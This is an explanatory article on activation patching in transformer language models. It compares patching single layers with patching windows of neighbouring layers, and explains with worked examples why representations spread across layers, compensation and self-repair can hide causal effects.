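# Patching one layer or a window of layers: how causal effects spread over neighbouring layers are missed and measured

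## What does it mean to replace the activations of one layer, or of several at once?

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal states of a neural network matter for a particular output. They run the network on one input and save its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They then run it on a second input and, partway through, overwrite some of the new activations with saved ones. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the overwritten states are involved in the network's different responses to the two inputs. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs, and is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

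The obvious way to search a deep network is to patch one layer, record the effect, undo the patch, and move to the next layer. Another way is to patch a short run of neighbouring layers, called a layer window, all at once. The two methods can give quite different pictures of the same network because of how it is structured.

### Token positions and layers

Most large language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) picture this as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds the vector for one token after one layer. Their main test model, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers, so a five-token prompt gives 240 cells that a researcher could patch.

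Within one token position, the state after layer l comes from a simple sum:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l−1) is the state after the previous layer, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The state after layer l is therefore the token's starting vector h(0) plus every attention and MLP output up to that point. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

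Attention in these models is causal, meaning the attention block at a given position draws only on that position and earlier ones. A patch therefore cannot alter earlier positions. For the same reason, if two prompts begin with the same words, their states at those words are identical in every layer, and swapping them changes nothing. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, so a change in the middle of the prompt affects the prediction only if some later attention block carries it to that position.

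### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the basic experiment with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt replaces "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so the right answer becomes "Rome". In the clean run, the researcher saves the model's activations on the clean prompt. In the corrupted run, the researcher records the model's output on the corrupted prompt. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one place in the grid with the one saved from the clean run. Everything after that place is computed as usual from the changed activation. If the model answers "Paris" in the patched run but not in the corrupted run, the patched activation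 matters for producing that answer.

The prompts must contain the same number of tokens so that each saved state has a matching position. Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of factual prompts that meet this condition. Meng and colleagues instead corrupt the input by adding random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so they do not need matching pairs. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. But noise does not supply a definite wrong answer like "Rome", and Zhang and Nanda suspect that it produces internal states unlike any that occurred in training. They recommend swapping words where possible.

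Putting clean states into the corrupted run, as in the Colosseum example, is called restoration, or denoising. Researchers can also put corrupted states into the clean run to see how much of the original answer disappears, which is called ablation by patching, or noising. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) links restoration to finding which activations are sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and ablation to finding which are necessary to keep it. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the two directions estimate different causal quantities, which are equal only under special conditions. They also describe ablation as the current default for ranking components by importance. The window experiments of Meng and colleagues and of Zhang and Nanda use restoration instead, so a large effect in them means that the patched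 states were enough to recover some of the answer, but not that they were necessary for it.

### Measuring how much comes back

A transformer's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A researcher can measure a patch's effect by the probability of "Paris", or by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *Attribution Patching* uses a logit difference between names. Its clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", its corrupted prompt has Mary giving the bag, and its measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

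Raw differences vary in size from prompt to prompt, so researchers usually divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs. The result is the normalised restoration:

R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

An R of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and an R of 1 means it closed the whole gap. In this made-up example, the model can, for simplicity, choose only between the tokens "Paris" and "Rome".

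| Run | Logit difference, Paris minus Rome | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 0.998 |
| Corrupted | −6 | 0.002 |
| Patched | −3.6 | 0.027 |

The patch recovers a fifth of the gap in logit differences: R = (−3.6 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 2.4 / 12 = 0.20. The same patch gives an R of about 0.02 in probabilities, because the softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1 and "Rome" is still much more likely in the patched run. So when a study finds that single layers have "almost no effect", it is worth checking which measure it used before drawing conclusions about the layers.

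The clean value of 6 is close to the average logit difference of 6.85 that Zhang and Nanda measured in GPT-2 XL on their 145 pairs. They prefer logit difference to probability, partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of their experiments on the names task, the corrupted run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03. No patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, however harmful the component, while a logit difference has no such lower limit.

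The measure needs a small extension for answers longer than one token. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, study models that read numbers off bar charts, and a number can take several tokens. They add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, subtract the total for the competing answer, and put the resulting margins into the same formula for R. They don't limit R to the range from 0 to 1. A negative R means that the patch moved the model further towards the corrupted answer, and an R above 1 means that the patched run favours the original answer more strongly than the clean run did.

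*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) is stricter, stating that normalised recovery cannot legitimately exceed 1. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the formula allows values above 1. But the results behind the remark do look like an error. In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1 or higher in every layer, including the earliest, and reached 1.38 on control questions. The paper attributes this to an invalid patch in the code for that model, and mentions that earlier versions of its protocol had failed silently.

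For ablation by patching, the natural measure is the share of the gap that the patch removes, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), which equals 1 − R.

### From one layer to a window

Suppose the model has L layers, numbered from 0 to L−1, and the researcher has chosen a window width w and the token positions to patch. With restoration, the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the states of all layers at the chosen positions.
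2. Start a run on the corrupted prompt.
3. When the run reaches layer s, overwrite the states at the chosen positions with the clean states from layer s. Let the run continue, and do the same at layer s+1 and at each layer after it, up to and including layer s+w−1.
4. Let the remaining layers run without interference, read the output and compute R.
5. Move s up by one and go back to step 2, until the window has reached the last layer.

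With w = 1 this is ordinary single-layer patching. With a larger w, all the replacements happen in the same pass, so the output reflects their joint effect. This effect is generally not the sum of the single-layer effects, so it has to be measured directly. Each window needs its own run, and a model with L layers has L − w + 1 windows. Niu and colleagues use windows of two and four layers and move them one layer at a time. One of their models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has 28 layers in its language part, which gives 25 windows of four.

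Graphs of the results usually show depth on the horizontal axis and place each window at its centre. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) plots a window covering layers l−1, l and l+1 at layer l. A window with an even number of layers has no middle layer, so Niu and colleagues plot it at the halfway point. Layers 10 to 13, for example, appear at 11.5. They then divide this position by L−1 to make models of different depths comparable. Meng and colleagues restore ten layers, from four below the plotted layer to five above it, and shorten the window where it would extend past either end of the model. Points near the edges of their graphs therefore represent fewer than ten layers.

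In a graph of ten-layer windows, a peak at layer 20 shows the effect of patching layers 16 to 25 together, though it is easy to misread as the effect of layer 20 alone. Zhang and Nanda make the same point about interpreting window results, and it applies even when the peak is sharp. Neighbouring points also share nine of their ten layers, so the curve will tend to look smooth whatever the individual layers do.

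### Residual states and component outputs

In step 3, the researcher can overwrite either the residual state after a layer, h(l), or a component output, such as the MLP's contribution m(l). The residual state is the whole running sum at that position, and a component output is a single term of that sum.

A residual patch replaces everything that has built up at the position so far: the starting vector and the contributions of all layers up to l. Component patches are much narrower. If the researcher restores only the MLP output of layer l, the new state is

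h(l) = h(l−1) from the corrupted run + a(l) from the corrupted run + m(l) from the clean run

and the clean term has to make itself felt against a background that still points to "Rome". Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that this holds for every component in a transformer, because the residual connection always carries information around whatever the researcher has patched. For a rough idea of the proportions, imagine that in the clean run each of ten layers adds one unit in the direction of "Paris" at some position, while in the corrupted run they add none. Restoring one layer's output brings back one unit. Restoring the residual state after the tenth layer brings back all ten. (This assumes that the other layers do not react to the patch, which in a real model they will.)

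Residual patches tend to show bigger effects, but they give less information about where an effect comes from. *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025), a programming tutorial, recommends them for a first sweep across layers and tokens, but warns that they show only that useful information is present at a place, not which block produced it. Some patches are guaranteed to have a big effect. Meng and colleagues note that restoring the last layer's state at the last token necessarily brings back the original prediction in full, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Restoring the residual state at every token position after any one layer also brings it back in full, because all later computation then starts from the same values as in the clean run. These cases are useful for checking the code, since an R other than 1 means a bug, but we learn nothing about the model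 from them.

Meng and colleagues restore MLP outputs or attention outputs across a run of consecutive layers, while Niu and colleagues restore the residual states themselves. A "four-layer window" can therefore mean replacing four of the terms added to the residual stream or four successive running totals of that stream. Readers who compare window results across papers need to know which of these the researchers replaced.

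### Small effects alone, a large effect together

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time in their causal tracing because restoring single MLP or attention outputs had "generally negligible" effects. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025), patching individual layers also had only marginal effects, so the researchers patched two-by-two blocks of states instead. They kept the blocks that small because they worried that a larger window might inflate the result. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* reports an average single-layer effect of about zero at all depths in LLaMA-2 13B. It did not try windows, but it lists patching across consecutive layers among the tests still needed to tell whether the processing is spread out or sits in one place that the single-layer patches failed to detect.

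Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to patch single layers first and to consider windows only if the individual effects seem small. This is sensible, but it means that researchers mostly use windows after single-layer patching has shown only small effects.

An example with invented numbers shows the pattern that needs explaining. A researcher restores the MLP output of one layer at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower" and gets an R of 0.02. Each of the next four layers, patched alone, gives about the same, so the five effects add up to about a tenth of the gap. Restoring all five outputs in one pass gives an R of 0.5. The single-layer results alone would have suggested that none of the five layers had much effect.

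## What does a window patch change that a single-layer patch leaves alone?

A joint patch can recover much more than separate patches, and following it layer by layer through the update rule, h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), helps show why. The result depends on whether the researcher replaces residual states, which are the less intuitive case, or component outputs.

### Only the last patch survives at its own position

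Suppose a researcher patches the residual states at a single token position over layers 10 to 13. At layer 10, the researcher overwrites the patched run's state with the clean one. Layer 11 adds its attention and MLP outputs to that state, but the researcher then overwrites the result with the clean layer-11 state, so nothing that layer 11 computed at this position survives. The same happens at layers 12 and 13. After layer 13, the position holds the clean layer-13 state, exactly as it would if the researcher had patched only layer 13.

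The first three patches can therefore affect the output only through other positions. Each layer's attention block takes as input the states after the previous layer, so a later token that attends to the patched position in layer 11, 12 or 13 gets clean information from the patch one layer earlier.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, account for this route through other positions when they test which layers a model needs to recall a fact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough to process the name, they feed the name's starting vector into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. This skips the layers in between at the name's own position. Later tokens could still attend to the name's states in those layers, so Hochman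 and colleagues replace those states with ones from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process the name, either at the name's own position or through later tokens.

They also use locking, which copies the state after one layer into all higher layers at the same position. Later tokens then attend to the same vector at each of those layers, which tests whether the model needed to process that position any further. A window patch also replaces states at several layers, but it gives each layer its own state from the clean run, so the rest of the network receives the same input from that position as it did in that run.

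### The window compared with its first and last layers

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Willis Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Chicago". For simplicity, let each word be one token. The starting vector of "Tower" is then the same in both prompts, and its states differ only because attention brings in information from the word before it. The researcher patches only "Tower".

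If the researcher patches only layer 10, the state at "Tower" is clean after that layer. But "Willis", one position earlier, is still corrupted, and the attention block of layer 11 can bring information from it into "Tower" again. A single-layer patch doesn't prevent this, because the later layers run without intervention. The clean state remains in the residual stream, which is a sum, but each later layer may add more corrupted information to it.

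Patching layer 13 alone removes everything that has built up at "Tower" by that layer. But in layers 11, 12 and 13, information from the corrupted "Tower" may already have reached "in", the word from which the model makes its prediction, and the patch at "Tower" cannot undo that.

Some invented numbers show how the two problems combine. Say that every layer's attention block adds one unit of "Willis" information to "Tower" whenever "Willis" is corrupted, and that "in" draws on "Tower" only in layers 12 and 16. The table gives the amount of wrong information at "Tower" on those two occasions. (Layers count from 0, so an unpatched "Tower" has collected 12 units by the time layer 12 starts.)

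| Patch at "Tower" | Wrong information at layer 12 | Wrong information at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 |
| Layer 10 only | 1 | 5 |
| Layer 13 only | 12 | 2 |
| Layers 10 to 13 | 0 | 2 |

The window does at least as well as either single patch on both occasions. It keeps "Tower" clean throughout its layers, so contamination starts again only in layer 14. How much this adds to R depends on how much the model relies on each occasion. If "in" took all its information in layer 16, the window would be no better than patching its last layer alone.

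Both problems show up in measurements by Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*. They study Laya, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each answer option consists of a name and a description, with a marker token in front, and the model computes one score at each marker. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and then restored states from the run with the original names, one layer at a time. These are their average values of R for a fine-tuned version with 28 layers, on 160 questions:

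| Restored states | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Option names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Restoring the markers at layer 12 has almost no effect because, as Khan and colleagues explain, the markers draw on the corrupted names again in layers 13 to 16. Restoring the names at layer 20 has little effect because the markers have already drawn on them. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17, and the model followed the misplaced name on 16% of questions, down from 67%. Laya's attention runs in both directions, unlike that of the causal models discussed so far, but neither problem depends on this difference.

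Khan and colleagues patched residual states only one layer at a time, but the update rule suggests what patching a window would do. Patching layers 12 to 16 at the markers should give an R near 0.90, the value for layer 16 alone, because the markers end the window in the same clean state. Patching the same layers at the names should give an R near 0.93, the value for layer 12 alone, because the markers would attend to clean names throughout. A window patch would therefore give about the same result as patching only its last layer at positions that collect information, or only its first layer at positions that supply it.

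*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word can fail, provides similar evidence from language models. Patching one position in any of layers 0 to 17 changed the probability of the unwanted word by less than 0.01, because later layers could still draw on the instruction at other positions. The same kind of patch at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had followed the instruction.

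*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports the opposite pattern at positions that supply information. In a 10-layer model, patches at the corrupted tokens in layer 0 had about 20 times the effect of patches elsewhere, but by layers 3 and 4 most of the effect had moved to other positions. The residual connection carried most of the early patches' effect forward, and attention changed it little. So new contamination of a patched position can be mild, and where it is, patching a window of layers adds little to patching its first layer alone.

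### When a window adds nothing

In some cases, patching a window of residual states has no effect beyond that of patching a single layer. A short proof from the update rule shows this, so it doesn't rest on experiments.

Suppose attention is causal, and let s be the first layer of the window and p the last patched position. If the patched positions include every position up to p whose state after layer s differs between the clean and corrupted runs, then patching layer s alone leaves every state at positions 1 to p clean, at layer s and in all later layers.

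1. The claim is true at layer s. The patch makes the patched positions clean, and the other positions up to p had the same state in both runs anyway.
2. Suppose the claim is true after some layer l. In layer l+1, the attention block at each position up to p draws only on positions up to p, and their states are all clean, so it gives its clean output. The MLP works from this output and the clean state before it, so it gives its clean output too. Adding these to the clean state gives the clean state after layer l+1.
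3. The claim therefore passes from each layer to the next, up to the end of the network.

The remaining patches in the window now replace clean states with identical copies. They change nothing at positions up to p, so later positions receive the same information as under the single patch, and the output is the same. The window effect therefore equals the single-layer effect at layer s for every window width w.

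In the Eiffel example, this happens when the researcher patches the changed word at its own position. The only word before "Willis" is "The", whose states are the same in both runs. So once the researcher patches in the clean "Eiffel" state after layer 10, layer 11 and all later layers produce the clean "Eiffel" state without further patching. Windows of two, four or twenty layers starting at layer 10 therefore all give the same R. That R can still be well below 1, because "Tower" and "in" received information from "Willis" in layers 0 to 10.

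The condition fails when the researcher patches only "Tower", because the state at the word before it also differs between the runs and is left unpatched. Meng and colleagues corrupt every token of the subject's name, so the condition fails for any residual patch that covers only the last token of a longer name. It can also fail when the prompts differ in two separate places. In one of their tests on the names task, Zhang and Nanda change both names in the opening words, "When John and Mary". The word "and" is the same in both prompts, but its state can differ after the first layer because it includes information from the first name. A residual patch covering only the two names would then leave the state at "and" corrupted. The resulting difference between patching the window and patching only its first layer might be tiny, since it depends on how much information the second name takes from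 "and", but the proof no longer guarantees that it is zero.

The same reasoning applies to windows that extend to the last layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) replaces the hidden states at layer l and every later layer, so that later layers do not suppress the restored signal as noise. The experiment covers all tokens except the first and the last two. If these tokens are patched with their clean states together, and the first token is the same in both prompts, the condition holds and the extra patches after layer l have no effect. If they are patched one at a time, corrupted tokens remain before the patched one, and the longer window can make a difference.

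Only the window's last layer matters when a researcher patches the final prompt token and measures the prediction of a one-token answer. Each patch at that token overwrites the previous one, and there are no later positions that could attend to the patched states. Patching layers 10 to 13 therefore has exactly the same effect as patching layer 13 alone. This is not guaranteed for answers of several tokens, because the later answer tokens can attend to the final prompt token in every layer.

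These identities are exact apart from rounding, so researchers can use them to test their code. Where the condition holds, if patching a window gives a different R from patching only its first layer, the code probably has a bug. Khan and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind by patching a layer with its own activations, and found a difference of 0.0.

### How plotting at the centre shifts the curve

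When patching a window has the same effect as patching its first layer alone, the usual practice of plotting each window at its centre creates a false difference between the two curves. A window over layers 10 to 13 has the same R as layer 10, but the graph shows it at 11.5. The window curve is therefore the single-layer curve shifted right by (w−1)/2 layers, where w is the number of layers in the window. If R falls with depth, this shift makes the window effect look larger than the single-layer effect at every depth.

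Suppose, again with invented numbers, that single-layer restoration is 0.90 at layer 10 and falls by 0.05 with each further layer. The single-layer value at a half layer is the average of the values at the two neighbouring layers.

| Window | Plotted at | R of the window | Single-layer R at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 13 | 11.5 | 0.90 | 0.825 |
| Layers 12 to 15 | 13.5 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
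| Layers 14 to 17 | 15.5 | 0.70 | 0.625 |

The window's apparent gain of 0.075 everywhere is just the slope of 0.05 times the shift of 1.5 layers. The apparent gain would be larger on a steeper curve or with a wider window. Restoration also drops below any given level 1.5 layers later, so information seems to remain available for longer than in the single-layer graph. In a 28-layer model with depth rescaled to 0–1, the shift is 1.5/27, or about 0.06.

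At the final token of the prompt, the curve shifts the other way, to the left, because the window has the same R as its last layer but is plotted at its centre. Restoration at the final token usually rises with depth, as the model gathers the information for its prediction there, so the shifted curve also looks higher. In both cases, a reader comparing the two curves by eye will tend to see a benefit from patching several layers, even though the extra patches had no effect.

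In the first case, the two curves should coincide if each window is plotted at its first layer, and any gap between them needs an explanation. For the final token, each window should be plotted at its last layer. When neither identity holds, no single plotting position is correct, and it is more informative to compare each window with the single-layer results at both of its ends. If the window's effect exceeds both, patching it has recovered something that neither single-layer patch recovers alone.

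### Windows of component outputs

When the researcher restores MLP or attention outputs, later patches do not overwrite earlier ones, because each clean term remains in the running sum to the end of the network. Every layer in the window can therefore contribute directly.

To compare the two kinds of window, let D(l) be the difference between the patched state and the clean state at one position after layer l. A D of zero means that the position is clean. For a window from layer s to layer e at that position, the update rule gives:

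- Residual states: D(e) = 0.
- Attention and MLP outputs together: D(e) = D(s−1).
- MLP outputs only: D(e) = D(s−1) + the attention differences from layers s to e.

An attention difference here is the attention output in the patched run minus the one in the clean run. The second line shows that restoring every component in the window stops the difference between the runs from growing, but does not remove the difference already present before the window. If we restore only the MLP outputs, the difference can still grow through the attention blocks.

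Suppose a position is 10 units away from its clean state when it enters layer 10, and every attention block and MLP adds another unit in the same direction. Four layers later, it is 18 units away. If the other components do not react to the patches, the results are as follows.

| Restored at layers 10 to 13 | Distance from clean after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| MLP output of layer 10 only | 17 |
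| All four MLP outputs | 14 |
| All MLP and attention outputs | 10 |
| Residual states | 0 |

The residual window does much better partly because its clean states also contain the contributions of layers 0 to 9. The proof about windows that add nothing does not apply to component outputs, because it requires the patched position to be clean after layer s, and restoring one component usually leaves D(s−1) in place.

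In real models, other components react to the patch. After a patch to the MLP output of layer 10 alone, the MLP of layer 11 computes its output from an input that is still mostly corrupted. It may add more information about Chicago, or it may respond to the clean term in some other way. If the window includes layer 11, the researcher replaces that output with the clean one. Zhang and Nanda suggest that joint patching may suppress corrupted information in this way, whereas a single-layer patch does not control what the other layers add.

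Holding the MLPs of layers 11 to 13 at their clean outputs also stops the clean output of layer 10 from influencing what those MLPs add at that position. It can still act directly through the residual stream, through the attention blocks inside the window, and through everything after layer 13. The window therefore keeps the MLP of layer 11 from working against the patch, and from adding more to the effect than its clean output does.

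*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) uses both kinds of patch to study how models switch between answering from the prompt and answering from what they learned in training. Residual patches on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct suggested that the switch was complete after layer 16, but they could not show that attention blocks in layers 13 to 16 brought in the relevant information. Widening the residual patch to a window does not show this either, because the last state in the window still contains everything added to the residual stream up to that layer.

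## How can a representation be spread over neighbouring layers so that a one-layer patch misses it?

In a distributed representation, a network holds a piece of content as a pattern over many units, and each unit also takes part in other patterns. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart set out the idea in 1986, in contrast to schemes that give every concept its own unit. Suppose two units take the values (1, 1) for Paris, (1, −1) for Rome and (−1, 1) for Madrid. Both units are needed to identify Paris, because the first has the same value for Paris and Rome, and the second has the same value for Paris and Madrid.

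Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, point out that patching neuron by neuron assumes that each neuron has its own causal role, so it will miss content distributed across neurons. They instead use a training procedure to find a combination of neurons to patch. They mention a simple network that carries out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly, but only in distributed representations.

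Patching a whole layer avoids the problem. Replacing the MLP output or the residual state at a position changes every unit of that vector together, so the patch copies all of a pattern within the layer. But a pattern can also extend over several layers, and then a one-layer patch misses part of it, just as a one-neuron patch would in the example of the three cities.

### Complementary and redundant layers

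Suppose that two neighbouring MLPs each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer in the clean run, and nothing in the corrupted run. A later component turns the sum into an output, and neither MLP reacts to the other. How single-layer patches turn out depends entirely on what the later component does with the sum. Here are two possible rules:

- Complementary layers: output = 4 × max(0, sum − 0.75)
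- Redundant layers: output = min(1, 2 × sum)

| MLPs with their clean output | Sum | Output, complementary | Output, redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoration starts from the bottom row. If the layers are complementary, restoring either one alone gives an R of 0, and restoring both gives 1. If they are redundant, restoring either one is enough to give 1. Ablation starts from the top row and gives the opposite pattern. Ablating either complementary layer alone removes the whole output, while ablating either redundant layer alone removes none of it. Complementary layers act as an AND gate and redundant layers as an OR gate.

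Restoring only single layers therefore misses complementary layers, and ablating only single layers misses redundant ones. Meng and colleagues found negligible effects when they restored single layers and larger effects when they restored windows. If the layers were redundant, restoring any one of them would have had a visible effect, so complementary layers fit the result better.

Trusting a null result only when both tests agree works for two layers that don't react to each other. Restoring one layer and ablating the other produce the same run, with the first clean and the second corrupted. The R from restoring one and the share lost by ablating the other therefore add up to 1, so they can't both be small.

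With more layers, restoring and ablating a single layer can both show no effect. Suppose ten layers each add 0.1 to a sum, and the output is min(1, max(0, 5 × (sum − 0.4))). Restoring any one layer brings the sum to 0.1, so the output stays at 0. Ablating any one layer leaves a sum of 0.9, so the output stays at 1. Yet restoring any six layers together gives an R of 1, and ablating any six brings the output to 0.

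These rules only describe how a later component combines what it receives. Neighbouring layers of a real model might come to share content in at least four ways, and these would not all give the same results when a single layer is patched.

### Several layers each write a part

The simplest possibility is that a model builds up content gradually across layers, as in Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that middle MLP layers accumulate facts about a subject. A model that plays the board game Othello is a cleaner example. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. On games outside its training data, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

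To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the model's activations. The error rate of these probes fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 4.8% after the third and 1.7% after the seventh, before rising to 4.6% after the last. The information about the board therefore becomes more accurate, or at least easier for a probe to extract, over most of the depth of the network. (A probe can't show by itself that the model uses this information.)

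If several layers each write part of a representation, restoring one layer's output brings back at most that layer's part. R will then be small if later components respond in proportion to the sum of the parts, and zero if they respond only to more than one part. A residual patch after the last contributing layer restores all the parts, as in the earlier example of ten layers that each add one unit. In a sweep of single-layer residual patches, R should rise over the layers that write the representation and then level off, as long as other positions have not yet read it.

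### Content that stays available to other positions

A different kind of spread arises when one layer writes the content and the residual stream carries it forward. Later tokens can then attend to it at several layers, as in the invented example where "in" attended to "Tower" at layers 12 and 16.

At the position that supplies the content, R should therefore fall with depth, as it did for the option names in Laya. If either of the two uses is enough on its own, ablating the state between them may have no effect, because the later token has already received the content. It is then easy to misread a null result at that layer as a sign that the content is gone.

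A feature that persists across layers can look like many separate features. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that earlier work analysing layers one by one found features with almost the same direction in many consecutive layers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a chain of seven steps that disappears once researchers describe the layers together. The survey also distinguishes persistence from several layers forming a feature together. If seven layers contain the same feature because the residual stream carried it through all of them, only the first had to write it, so a patch that restores the outputs of the other six would bring back none of it.

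### Later layers that compensate

After a single-layer patch, all later layers can still respond to the change and undo much of its effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention block or MLP with its output from each of 15 other prompts in turn. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

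They compared two measures of a block's importance:

- The direct effect is what the block itself adds to the logit through the residual stream, with all other blocks held at their normal outputs.
- The total effect is how far the logit changes when the researcher ablates the block and the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a block also removes its input to later blocks. In examples from McGrath and colleagues, ablating an attention block led the attention block of layer 20 to add more to the logit. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

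The late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also contributed by lowering it less after the researchers removed an attention block that raised it. Across the middle layers, where they were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A block's direct effect best predicted the response to its removal at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so these figures do not describe attention blocks taking over from one another.

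McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two responses. A component normally outputs x = u, and a later component adds f, so the final output is y = x + f.

- In self-repair, f is normally 0 but becomes u if the researcher changes x. The output stays at u.
- In erasure, f is always −x. The output stays at 0.

Ablating x has no effect in either case, but extending their example to a joint patch shows how the two differ. Suppose u is 0 in the corrupted run, so x and f are both 0 there. In the self-repair case, patching both corrupted values into the clean run reduces y from u to 0, which reveals the effect that the single patch missed. In the erasure case, y is already 0 in the clean run, and the joint patch doesn't change it because x and f together contribute nothing to the output.

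If compensation restores 70% of the lost effect, a block that directly contributes 10 logits would appear to contribute 3. A researcher would seriously underestimate the block's effect but still notice it. Compensation of this size can make a moderate effect look weak, but it can't explain why a block with a large direct effect would seem to do nothing.

The study ablated one block at a time in one model, on factual prompts. McGrath and colleagues say experiments with several ablations are needed to find out whether the responding layers replace the missing features or only raise the same logit. Researchers who had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, was the cause. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out for their model, which was trained without dropout.

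### Correction by the very next layer

Neighbouring layers also work against each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

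Patrawala and colleagues also intervened to test whether one layer responds to the other, which a negative average doesn't show. They multiplied one layer's contribution by different factors and recorded what the next layer added. The opposition grew roughly in line with the factor. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer tended to add something in the missing direction, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution creates states that do not occur in normal use, and that this response may be a separate form of self-repair.

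The next layer's response also depends on the direction of the change. If a patch changes the residual stream by a small amount Δ, then in certain directions the next layer adds about λΔ, leaving (1 + λ)Δ. For the strongest components of a layer's contribution, Patrawala and colleagues found one cluster of λ values near −1 and another near 0.5. The next layer cancels the change when λ is −1 and makes it 50% larger when λ is 0.5. It could therefore remove part of a restored output and strengthen the rest.

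This possible explanation for weak single-layer effects doesn't fit the best-known case. Meng and colleagues found negligible single-layer effects in GPT-2 XL, but Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction in GPT-2. Unless GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, differs from the version Patrawala and colleagues tested, something else must account for the negligible effects.

### Editing the Othello model layer by layer

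Li and colleagues had to deal with this kind of correction when they tested whether their Othello model uses its internal board. They chose one square in a partial game and changed the model's activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. If the model uses the board, its predicted moves should then be legal on the altered board.

They expected an edit to one layer to fail, because later layers would bring in information from board representations that the edit had not touched. So they edited the state at the last move after the fourth layer, then edited it again after each layer through the eighth. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the model's top choices and any legal moves missing from them. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On boards that no legal game could produce,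 the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

An example in their appendix supports the reason they gave. After they flipped the disc on square C4 in the fifth layer, the probe showed that the sixth layer had flipped it back. The correction stopped when they repeated the edit in later layers. They edited only the last move's position, so attention could bring back the original board from earlier moves, much as "Willis" contaminates a patched "Tower".

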